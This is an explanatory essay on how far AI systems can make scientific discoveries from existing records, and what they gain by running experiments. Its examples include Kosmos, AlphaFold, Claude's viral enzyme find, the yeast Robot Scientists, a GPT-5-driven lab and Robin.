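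Comparing two drugs that doctors give to similar patients also helps observational estimates match experiments. For three diabetes trials in RCT-DUPLICATE, the closest substitute for a placebo group in the claims data was patients taking a much cheaper class of drugs. The team expected those patients to differ in income and social background, which claims barely record. One of the trials found that its drug made no difference to heart problems (hazard ratio 1.00), while the claims data showed a 19% reduction.

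These conditions make a good estimate more likely, but they don't identify the bad ones. Wang and Schneeweiss ran checks similar to placebo tests on 35 outcomes for which they already knew roughly what to expect, such as a known side effect. Six checks failed, but in five of those cases the emulation still agreed with its trial. Six emulations gave a combined estimate that differed significantly from the trial's, and five of them had passed their checks. The numbers are small, and some of those six emulations were wrong because they answered a different question from the trial, which such checks aren't designed to detect. Still, the checks alone would have been a poor guide to which estimates to trust.

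An AI system that had read all these comparisons could learn how far off observational estimates usually are and how uncertain to be about new ones. But it couldn't correct them by shifting them all in one direction, because the errors in the 2026 review's 106 pairs nearly cancel out on average. It would need to know which estimates were too high and which were too low. The observational studies of hormones and heart attacks had consistently found effects in the same direction, and researchers worked out what was wrong with them only after a trial contradicted them.

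## What have AI systems discovered without running experiments?

Estimating a drug's effect from records is one of the harder tasks for a system that can't experiment. AI systems have done better in mathematics, where they needed no data about the world, and in biology, where they mostly relied on experiments people had already done or searched databases too large for anyone to read. One program worked out the law of gravity from the movements of the planets.

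### Mathematics

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers must be added to make another fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler was wrong. This discovery required no observations because the rules of arithmetic fix the answer. A proof doesn't require any either, because every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

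AI systems have recently settled much harder questions this way. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. On 2 December Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operations that turn and stretch a space. When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operation on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space also keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude built an operation that doesn't. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December 2026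 that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

An AI system can fail often and still be useful when its results are easy to check. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that month by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on or solved roughly one in eleven. The other attempts used only computing time. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, which someone could find just by reading them.

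*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics and the search for better computer programs with biomedicine. In the first two, a system can generate many candidates and check each one at almost no cost, often immediately. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative. If a laboratory had 4,000 candidate drugs and could test ten every three months, it would need a hundred years to test them all. Unlike a checked proof, a failed test would also leave doubt, because the drug might not work, the dose might have been too low, or the cells might have been unhealthy.

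Applying mathematics to the world requires observations. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But physical space doesn't have to obey those axioms, and near the Sun it deviates from them slightly. Physicists had to measure starlight to confirm that.

### Records full of experiments

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is probably the best-known scientific success of AI, and it runs no experiments. But DeepMind trained the 2020 version on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 measured structures. To measure one, researchers typically purify the protein, crystallize it and fire X-rays at the crystals. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) notes that a single experiment of this kind can take months and cost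 thousands of dollars. At three months each, 170,000 structures would take one person over 40,000 years.

AlphaFold also uses purely observational evidence. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. The two therefore tend to change together as the protein evolves, and a program can detect this by comparing the same protein in thousands of species. These correlations suggest which parts touch, and the measured structures show how such patterns correspond to shapes.

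AlphaFold learned to predict the result of one difficult measurement, a protein's structure, from 170,000 earlier results of the same measurement. It did not learn causes from correlations, because measuring a structure isn't an intervention: researchers don't set the protein's shape. Laboratories also provide the data for testing its predictions. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* explains that the organisers of CASP, a long-running contest in structure prediction, compare entries with crystal structures that haven't been published yet.

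A predicted protein shape can lead to further discoveries. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by searching for sequences that resemble a known one, but distant relatives may have similar shapes even when their sequences are very different. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues combined AlphaFold's structures with older software to find previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, which cut RNA. But a shape alone doesn't show what a protein does in a living cell. DeepMind also didn't design AlphaFold to predict whether a single mutation will make a protein fall apart, which is a question about an intervention.

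The laboratory matters even more when a system designs proteins that don't exist yet. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. If designs for the same target succeed independently, a laboratory now has to test 7 to 13 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, instead of 19 to 29. But Claude couldn't tell which of its designs would bind, so someone still had to make and test them.

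### Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, is closer to a general AI scientist. A researcher gives it a dataset and a question. AI agents then spend up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and deciding what to look into next. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Research groups that tried it estimated that a full run did about six months of their own work.

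To test how reliable the reports are, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the reports. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
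| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A typical "discovery" in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall rate about five would be wrong. Interpretations were the least accurate, but only 19 were checked, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Mitchener and colleagues think interpretations did worst because Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. Another likely reason is that interpretations are often explanations of a pattern, and several explanations may fit the same data. The checkers also accepted a statement if they could reproduce the analysis or find support in the literature, so even the 85.5% figure doesn't measure how many of the claims would survive a new experiment.

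What Kosmos could discover depended largely on how people had produced the data. In a solar cell study, engineers had built equipment that set temperature, humidity and solvent vapour independently, and had used it to make many cells under different conditions. Because the engineers had already done these interventions, Kosmos could learn a lot by analysing their records. It correctly identified humidity during heating as the most important factor. It also found that the cells' current fell steadily as solvent vapour increased, which nobody had reported and the researchers later confirmed.

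Another dataset came from mice in which researchers had switched on brain cells that lower body temperature. They let some of the mice cool to about 22 °C and kept others warm, and only the cooled mice suffered less brain damage. Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains and concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers had reached the same conclusion in work they hadn't yet published. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were also making more nucleotides from scratch, but couldn't, because the data showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making or using it. Settling this would have taken another experiment, with measurements over time.

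Kosmos used a natural experiment to study scarring of the heart. People inherit genetic variants more or less at random, and some variants raise the level of a particular protein in the blood. Such a variant can serve as an instrument for estimating the protein's effect on the heart, provided that it affects the heart only through that protein. Kosmos found that a protein called SOD2 seems to protect against scarring. A human analysis of the same data also ranked SOD2 first and included 31 of the 32 proteins on Kosmos's list. People had told Kosmos which statistical packages to use, so the agreement shows that it can carry out a method well, but both analyses would share any error in the method's assumptions. Kosmos also suggested that one variant might change the level of SOD2 by disrupting a binding site that the standard databases don't list at that position. Laboratory tests were under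 way when the paper appeared.

Mitchener and colleagues present one finding as entirely new. As mice age, genes for "flippases", enzymes that keep a particular fat on the inside of the cell membrane, become less active in certain neurons that are vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease. When this fat reaches the outside, it marks the cell for immune cells to eat. Kosmos proposed that this is how the neurons die. The team found the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a similar one in human brains. Both checks support the correlation, but sick neurons might lose their flippases for some other reason. Testing the proposed cause would require restoring the enzymes in old mice and seeing whether more neurons survive.

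### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Confounding isn't a problem when the discovery is simply that something exists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team gave the agents a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

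One agent was looking at the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene when it noticed evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why ordinary software would probably have missed the repeats. Such software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it overlooks other oddities. Human experts notice these oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences.

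The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the virus's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of all viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last updated on 28 October, still describes the system's function as unknown.

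It is also unclear who first found the system, whose repeats can be seen without an experiment. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts of his thesis and analyses of such systems in a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished one, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the biology team has no access to them,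 The New York Times reported in September. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre's work is public.

The history of CRISPR suggests what AI systems may discover next without experiments. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't know what they were for. In 2005 three groups compared the DNA between the repeats with public databases, found that some of it matched viruses, and suggested that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection. An AI system could have made that inference, since it required only records. But the idea remained a hypothesis until 2007, when scientists at a food company inserted pieces of viral DNA between the repeats of a yogurt bacterium. The bacteria became resistant to the matching viruses, and lost the resistance when the scientists removed the pieces.

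### Learning gravity from the planets

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos et al., 2022) provides the best evidence that a machine can learn a law of nature from observation alone. Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of the movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that matched what the network had learned, and the search produced Newton's law of gravity. The method also worked out the masses of the bodies, which were not given to it.

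We can do a small version of this by hand. For a planet in a nearly circular orbit, the acceleration towards the Sun is proportional to r/T², where r is the distance from the Sun and T is the time the planet takes to go round. Setting all the values to 1 for the Earth gives:

| Planet | Distance (r) | Period (T) | Acceleration (r/T²) | 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
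| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The last two columns agree, so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. But we calculated accelerations only because Newton taught us that forces cause them. Johannes Kepler, who discovered how the periods and distances are related, thought that the Sun pushed the planets along their paths. Someone with that idea would calculate speeds from the same figures and find, correctly, that they fall with the square root of the distance, but would not find the law of gravity.

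Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network (force equals mass times acceleration, and forces between two bodies are equal and opposite). They also assumed, correctly, that the force law is the same in every place and direction. The remaining task was to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a model without this help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of planetary positions, and it learned to predict a planet's next position very well. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on the planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But its predicted forces were wrong, and symbolic regression on them produced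 a nonsensical law.

The model could do its task without the law, just as a person can continue a half-drawn ellipse without knowing why planets move in ellipses. The built-in physics is the most likely explanation for the difference in results, but the studies don't isolate its effect because they also differ in other ways, including how they extracted the force.

Prior knowledge other than Newton's laws can also work. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) describes an algorithm that assumes a single unknown function governs all motion and learns it from simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and the dwarf planet Ceres. Without learning Newton's laws, the algorithm correctly predicted the path of a device launched from Earth's orbit at a higher speed than Earth's. Launching a device is an intervention, so the algorithm predicted the result of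 an intervention after learning only from observations.

Duraisamy argues that static data can't teach an AI model about interventions, and that learning about them takes interaction with the world or a reliable causal model of it. The programs that succeeded with planetary data are an exception to the first part of this claim, but they support the second, since they started with a good part of a causal model. The solar system is also unusually easy to learn from because space is almost empty, few forces matter, and most of the bodies that exert them are visible. It lacks the confounding found in diet studies, where people's reasons for choosing a food can themselves affect their health. Duraisamy's example of a discovery that needed an experiment is Michael Faraday's finding that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, made decades before there was a theory to deduce it from.

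### How astronomers and geologists manage

Hidden causes do occur in astronomy. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin searched there and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Mercury was straying too, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's drift in 1915. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, and further observations showed which conclusion was right.

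Astronomers are active learners because they choose where to point their telescopes, though they don't intervene on what they study. A system that only reads archives lacks this choice unless somebody makes new observations for it.

Astronomers also wait for natural experiments. In 2017, detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and gamma rays arrived 1.7 seconds later. To arrive so close together after such a long journey, the waves and the gamma rays must have travelled at almost exactly the same speed, which ruled out a number of rival theories of gravity. No one could have arranged the collision, but people had to build the detectors and have them running to observe it.

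Experiments on Earth help astronomers interpret many of these observations. Astronomers know the Sun contains sodium because sunlight has dark lines at the wavelengths that sodium absorbs in a laboratory. In 1868 they saw a yellow line that matched no known element and attributed it to a new one, helium. Chemists didn't isolate helium on Earth until 1895, so the discovery came from observation, but it depended on laboratories having already catalogued the lines of other elements.

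Geologists often test a theory by predicting what they will find in a place where nobody has looked. If the Atlantic is widening from a ridge in the middle, the oldest sediment at each site on the sea floor should be older the further the site is from the ridge. In 1968 a ship drilled a line of holes across the South Atlantic, and the sediment fitted this prediction. Its ages implied that the sea floor was moving away from the ridge at about two centimetres a year on each side. Such a regular pattern would be hard to explain any other way.

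Geologists experiment when they can. In the 1960s Denver had a series of small earthquakes that seemed to follow the rate at which an army plant was pumping waste water into a deep well. This correlation didn't prove that the pumping caused the earthquakes, because Colorado also has natural ones. So from 1969 US Geological Survey researchers controlled the water pressure in an oil field at Rangely, Colorado. Earthquakes became frequent when they raised the pressure above a certain level and nearly stopped when they lowered it.

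## What have AI systems gained by running their own experiments?

The geologists at Rangely could test their idea about earthquakes because they controlled the pumps. AI systems have had similar control over some laboratory equipment since 1990, when Jan Żytkow and colleagues first connected one to instruments (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Ross King has spent more than twenty years building "Robot Scientists", which choose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next one. His first Robot Scientist gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of experiment matters.

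### Finding a gene's job by feeding yeast

That robot studied baker's yeast. Biologists have strains of yeast that each lack a single gene. If the missing gene encodes an enzyme, the chemical step that the enzyme carries out may stop. Yeast that needs the step to make an essential compound won't grow unless somebody adds the right nutrient to its food.

*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of the yeast gene YPR060C. Yeast makes several essential amino acids from a substance called chorismate, and it makes two of them by first turning chorismate into prephenate. A strain without YPR060C doesn't grow on plain food or with added chorismate, so the missing step must come after chorismate. Added prephenate does restore growth, so the missing step must be the one that turns chorismate into prephenate.

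Deleting a gene and adding a nutrient are both interventions, and the robot's software works out which combination to try next. It repeats four steps:

1. List the hypotheses that fit the results so far, each of which pairs the gene with a chemical step.
2. Use a model of the yeast's chemistry to work out, for each possible experiment, which hypotheses predict growth.
3. Choose an experiment, have the robot mix the ingredients, and measure whether the yeast grows.
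4. Drop the hypotheses that predicted the wrong result, and start again.

For the choice in the third step, King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give a formula that estimates what it will cost to finish the whole investigation if the robot runs experiment t next:

cost(t) ≈ C + c × [p × J(growth) + (1 − p) × J(no growth)]

Here C is the price of the experiment, c is the average price of the others, and p is the probability that the yeast will grow. J is roughly the number of further experiments needed after each result. (It is the entropy of the remaining hypotheses, with each logarithm rounded up to a whole number of experiments.)

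Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and the other experiments cost £50 on average. Experiment A costs £10 but can only confirm or exclude one hypothesis. There is a 7 in 8 chance that it leaves seven, and narrowing those to one would take about three more experiments, so the estimated total is £141. Experiment B costs £30 and splits the eight hypotheses into two groups of four. Narrowing either group to one would take two more experiments, so the estimated total is £130, and the robot runs B even though A is cheaper to run.

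### Chosen, cheap and random experiments

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) compared this rule with two simpler ones: picking experiments at random and always running the cheapest one left. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the task. The system had to rediscover the functions of eight genes using nine nutrients, added singly or in pairs. That allowed 45 experiments per gene, or 360 in total, which would have taken the robot over 180 days. Each method got five rounds, or ten days.

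The robot's rule for choosing experiments cut costs threefold compared with running the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. It also became accurate in fewer rounds than either. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task, and the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot.

The hundredfold figure probably overstates how well the rule chose experiments. One of the nine nutrients, phosphoenolpyruvate, cost about 15 times as much as the next most expensive. It appears in a fifth of the possible experiments and accounts for almost nine tenths of the average cost of a random one. Much of the saving must therefore have come from avoiding this nutrient. Always running the cheapest experiment also avoids it, so the threefold saving over that strategy is better evidence that informative experiments are worth paying for.

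The task was also easy in some respects, because the researchers already knew the answers and had a good model of this part of the yeast's chemistry. But about a quarter of the robot's growth readings were wrong, and a technician still had to carry plates to and from the incubators.

### New yeast genes

Adam, a fully automated successor, repeated the 2004 task without the technician and did slightly better, according to *Supporting Online Material*, the supplement to the team's 2009 paper. The researchers then gave Adam a problem they couldn't solve themselves. Biologists know yeast must have certain enzymes, because it carries out the reactions those enzymes catalyze, but nobody had found the genes for them.

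Since the 1950s, biologists had studied an enzyme that helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, but they had not established which genes encode it. Adam's software found a rat gene for the same enzyme in a database, then searched the yeast genome for similar genes and found three. If one of these encoded the enzyme, a strain without it should respond unusually to nutrients close to the enzyme's step in the lysine pathway, and Adam had three such nutrients in stock.

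For each test, the robot Adam grew the altered strain and normal yeast with and without the nutrient, repeating each of the four combinations 24 times on a 96-well plate. It found the predicted difference for all three genes. The team's own laboratory tests supported the same conclusion, though the team calls it only probable for one gene.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam ran experiments to test 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. It confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with high confidence. The researchers found supporting evidence for another six in the scientific literature.

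Adam's throughput mattered a good deal. Fourteen of the 20 genes have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast's DNA that may partly compensate for a missing gene, so deleting one gene often changes growth only slightly. Adam detected such small changes by repeating each measurement many times, making over 6.6 million in all. It could test all 20 hypotheses, so it didn't have to choose among them.

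Adam also made at least one likely mistake. It concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Its model predicted that 11 nutrients would affect the altered strain differently from normal yeast, and all 11 did. These results made the glutaminase hypothesis look very strong, but they couldn't distinguish it from another explanation. There is good evidence that the gene helps to control other enzymes, which could produce the same results. Adam never considered this better explanation because its model didn't include any control of this kind.

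### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a much larger loop. They connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and had it try to make a protein more cheaply using cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, the contents of broken-up bacteria make a protein in a tube from DNA and a few dozen other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, robots mixed them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

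Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds over six months:

| Round | Mixtures tested | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 designed mixtures with no examples | Starting point |
| 2 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 3,586 | Some ingredients GPT-5 had asked for | Lower cost, higher yield |
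| 4 | 3,211 | Internet access, data-analysis tools, a paper with the best existing recipe, better DNA and cell extract | Large improvement in both |
| 5 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for grading the designs | Similar cost, higher yield |

The paper gives the total number of mixtures as 29,527 in one place and 36,000 in another. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more. The $698 figure comes from the earlier paper, so the two costs are from different laboratories.

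It is hard to say how much of this gain came from learning between rounds. The largest improvement came in round 4, when the team changed several things at once. By then GPT-5 had also seen the best existing recipe, although it had suggested several of that recipe's important ingredients before seeing it. The results don't include a comparison with a fixed plan or random mixtures.

Such a comparison would have been useful because a set of 36,000 mixtures could include one that beat the old record by chance. If one in 10,000 sensible mixtures beat the record, a random set of that size would have a 97% chance of including at least one, without any learning.

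Confounding can also occur when a system runs its own experiments. In round 6, mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap ingredient, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. Robots set the contents of each well, so the yields show what each mixture does. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine, and may have added it mostly to recipes that were better in other ways. Isolating spermidine's effect would require adding it to a random half of otherwise identical mixtures. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

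The experiments still relied on Ginkgo's staff, who wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought the new ones and improved the cell extract. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the result covers one protein in one system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced six in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

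### Robin and its human hands

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, suggests experiments and analyses the results, but has no robot to carry them out. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a drug for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching several hundred papers, Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells swallow more waste, and listed 30 existing drugs that might do this.

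The loop was short. Researchers tested Robin's top five candidates, and one called Y-27632 worked. Robin suggested an experiment to find out which genes the drug affects, which the researchers ran, and then proposed more drugs. They tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that the first round also had ten drugs.)

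With so few drugs, throughput can't explain the result. Robin's literature search explains part of it, because it had turned up a paper reporting that Y-27632 helps such cells swallow more. The loop then led from Y-27632 to a better drug of the same type. Ghareeb and colleagues don't report testing a random or expert-chosen set of drugs for comparison, so we can't tell how much better Robin's choices were than those would have been.

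Robin's reading of the data was also less reliable than its choice of drug. Its analysis found that ripasudil increased the swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. People had to write the instructions for its analyses, and they replaced the test material it suggested with fluorescent beads that were easier to get.

Nature published the work in May 2026. The paper includes further tests in human retinal cells and a second candidate, the experimental drug KL001. Nature Asia notes that either drug would still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials.

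Robin chooses drugs differently from how the 2004 robot chose nutrients. A language model compares the candidates in pairs and ranks them by the strength of the scientific case for each. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that Google's Co-Scientist, a similar system, assigns no explicit probabilities to its hypotheses and has no step for designing experiments. Ranking by plausibility is reasonable for finding a drug that works but less suitable for finding out why it works, because the most informative experiment is often one whose result nobody can predict.

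### Were the A-Lab's compounds new?

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues originally reported in Nature in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed the first recipes based on published ones, and if a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another. The first recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds, so most of the reported successes came from applying the existing literature quickly. The system found recipes for the other six by using the results of failed attempts.

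Other chemists soon disputed whether the compounds were new. In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One problem they found was that the A-Lab's software was unreliable at identifying compounds from X-ray patterns.

Another criticism was that the predicted compounds had each kind of atom in its own place in the crystal. In real crystals, two metals often share the same places at random, and many of these disordered materials were already known. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the project, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that people could analyse the samples better.

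If the critics are right, the A-Lab made a mistake much like Adam's. It ran experiments but interpreted the results using a list of possibilities that left out the correct one. More experiments of the same kind would have raised its count of reported successes without revealing the problem.

### What the loop adds to throughput

Running experiments in a loop can also reveal a system's mistakes, if somebody includes the right controls. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a Google system that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In a search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system seemed to have found a better binder, but control experiments showed that the molecule wasn't really recognizing its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. If it had only predicted which molecules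 bind, the error would have remained until somebody else tested the prediction. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still check the designs and supervise the robot.

Two other projects in late 2026 go further in choosing what to study. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, King's group has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot it originally built to find drugs. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that Eve can now identify open questions about yeast, propose experiments and refine its knowledge using the results. In chemistry, Google and the company Molecule.one used AI agents and an automated laboratory to pick a promising area, then plan, run and analyse the experiments within a month. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, says the project would have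 failed without people but saved them much of the work.

High throughput alone is not enough, because there are too many possible experiments to run them all. King and colleagues calculated in 2005 that testing all of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes with every pair of 500 nutrients would take 1.5 billion experiments. A robot that started 1,000 a day, the rate they planned for Adam, would need about 4,000 years. A system therefore has to choose which experiments to run, and in theory the advantages of choosing well can be enormous. But only the 2004 study measured the advantage while keeping the rest of the laboratory the same, and it found a threefold improvement over a sensible, simple rule. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine.

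### Does a scientist have to experiment?

The writer Sarah Constantin argues that an AI system working only from existing data isn't yet a scientist. It may find connections everyone has missed, and she thinks that searching and adapting existing knowledge could eventually matter more to science than specialized models do. But such a system depends on data that human scientists collected. She thinks one of the most important differences in principle between AI systems and people disappears once a system can suggest experiments, see the results and try again, because it can then learn about causes and not just correlations.

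Robin is closer to being a scientist than AlphaFold by this test, even though neither does physical lab work. The argument is weaker as a claim about what a system can learn, because a system trained on records can also read about interventions, and astronomers do science without intervening on stars.

Constantin's more distinctive point is that published results usually come after people have solved the practical problems. Ideally, she writes, a system would get enough sensor logs to learn how physical projects go wrong and how to repair them.

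The Ginkgo project shows what such logs can contain. In the first round, yields from mixtures meant to be identical varied by more than 40% on some plates, and GPT-5 described this as a problem in its notes. The staff diluted several ingredients so that the equipment could dispense them more accurately. They also switched to a different form of one ingredient and changed the acidity of another to keep both dissolved. Typical variation then fell to 17%. A table of the final yields would include none of this, so a system that had read only such tables might propose the original ingredients again.

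This is a good argument for keeping better records as well as for letting AI systems experiment. If a laboratory published its logs, a system that never experiments could learn from them too. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the Nature papers on Robin and Co-Scientist both call for better access to negative and unpublished results. But a log can't show what would have happened if someone had tried a different repair, and few laboratories publish their failures.

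King makes a similar distinction. He writes that valuable predictions don't make a predictive model an AI scientist, and that any break in the loop turns the system back into a tool. In his view, AI can already do each part of science separately, and the main problem is combining them. He thinks the field is ahead of schedule for its goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050.

But King says that no existing system has the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People still choose the field and largely determine the instruments, the materials and the kinds of hypothesis a system can consider. He says that more autonomous systems will need abilities such as inventing new kinds of experiment and telling a failed theory from a failed experiment.

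The second of these is a practical problem even in a well-run laboratory. On one plate that GPT-5 designed, a unit-conversion error left every well with glucose and ribose as its only added ingredients, and no protein formed. Anyone who trusted the plan would have counted that plate as evidence against 78 different recipes.

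## Can a model trained only on records learn how to experiment?

A student can learn from a textbook how to run a blind taste test, with cups that look alike and somebody else pouring. But she has to run the test, or ask someone who has, to find out whether her flatmate can tell two brands of cola apart.

An AI model can be passive in training but not in use. A model is passive in training if it learns only from data that others collected, and passive in use if it can't run or request an experiment while answering a question. Records might teach a model how to experiment, and it could then use that skill if people let it.

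### Learning by imitation

This idea goes back to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They built artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and a different causal graph. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed how the others responded. It then picked the intervention that would make a given variable, such as E, as large as possible. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the expert's actions from recordings, so the network never acted during training.

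The recordings covered 1,277 graphs, and D didn't affect E in any of them, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new worlds where D was the main influence on E. The network tested the variables, found that E responded to D, and used this to raise E. It would have ignored D if it had only memorized which variables affect which. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices were closer to the best ones than those of simple rules such as repeating whatever had produced the highest E so far.

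This worked only because the network could intervene in the new worlds. It did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental steps or only let it observe the variables. The network had learned from records how to find out what affects E, but it still had to run the experiments in each new world.

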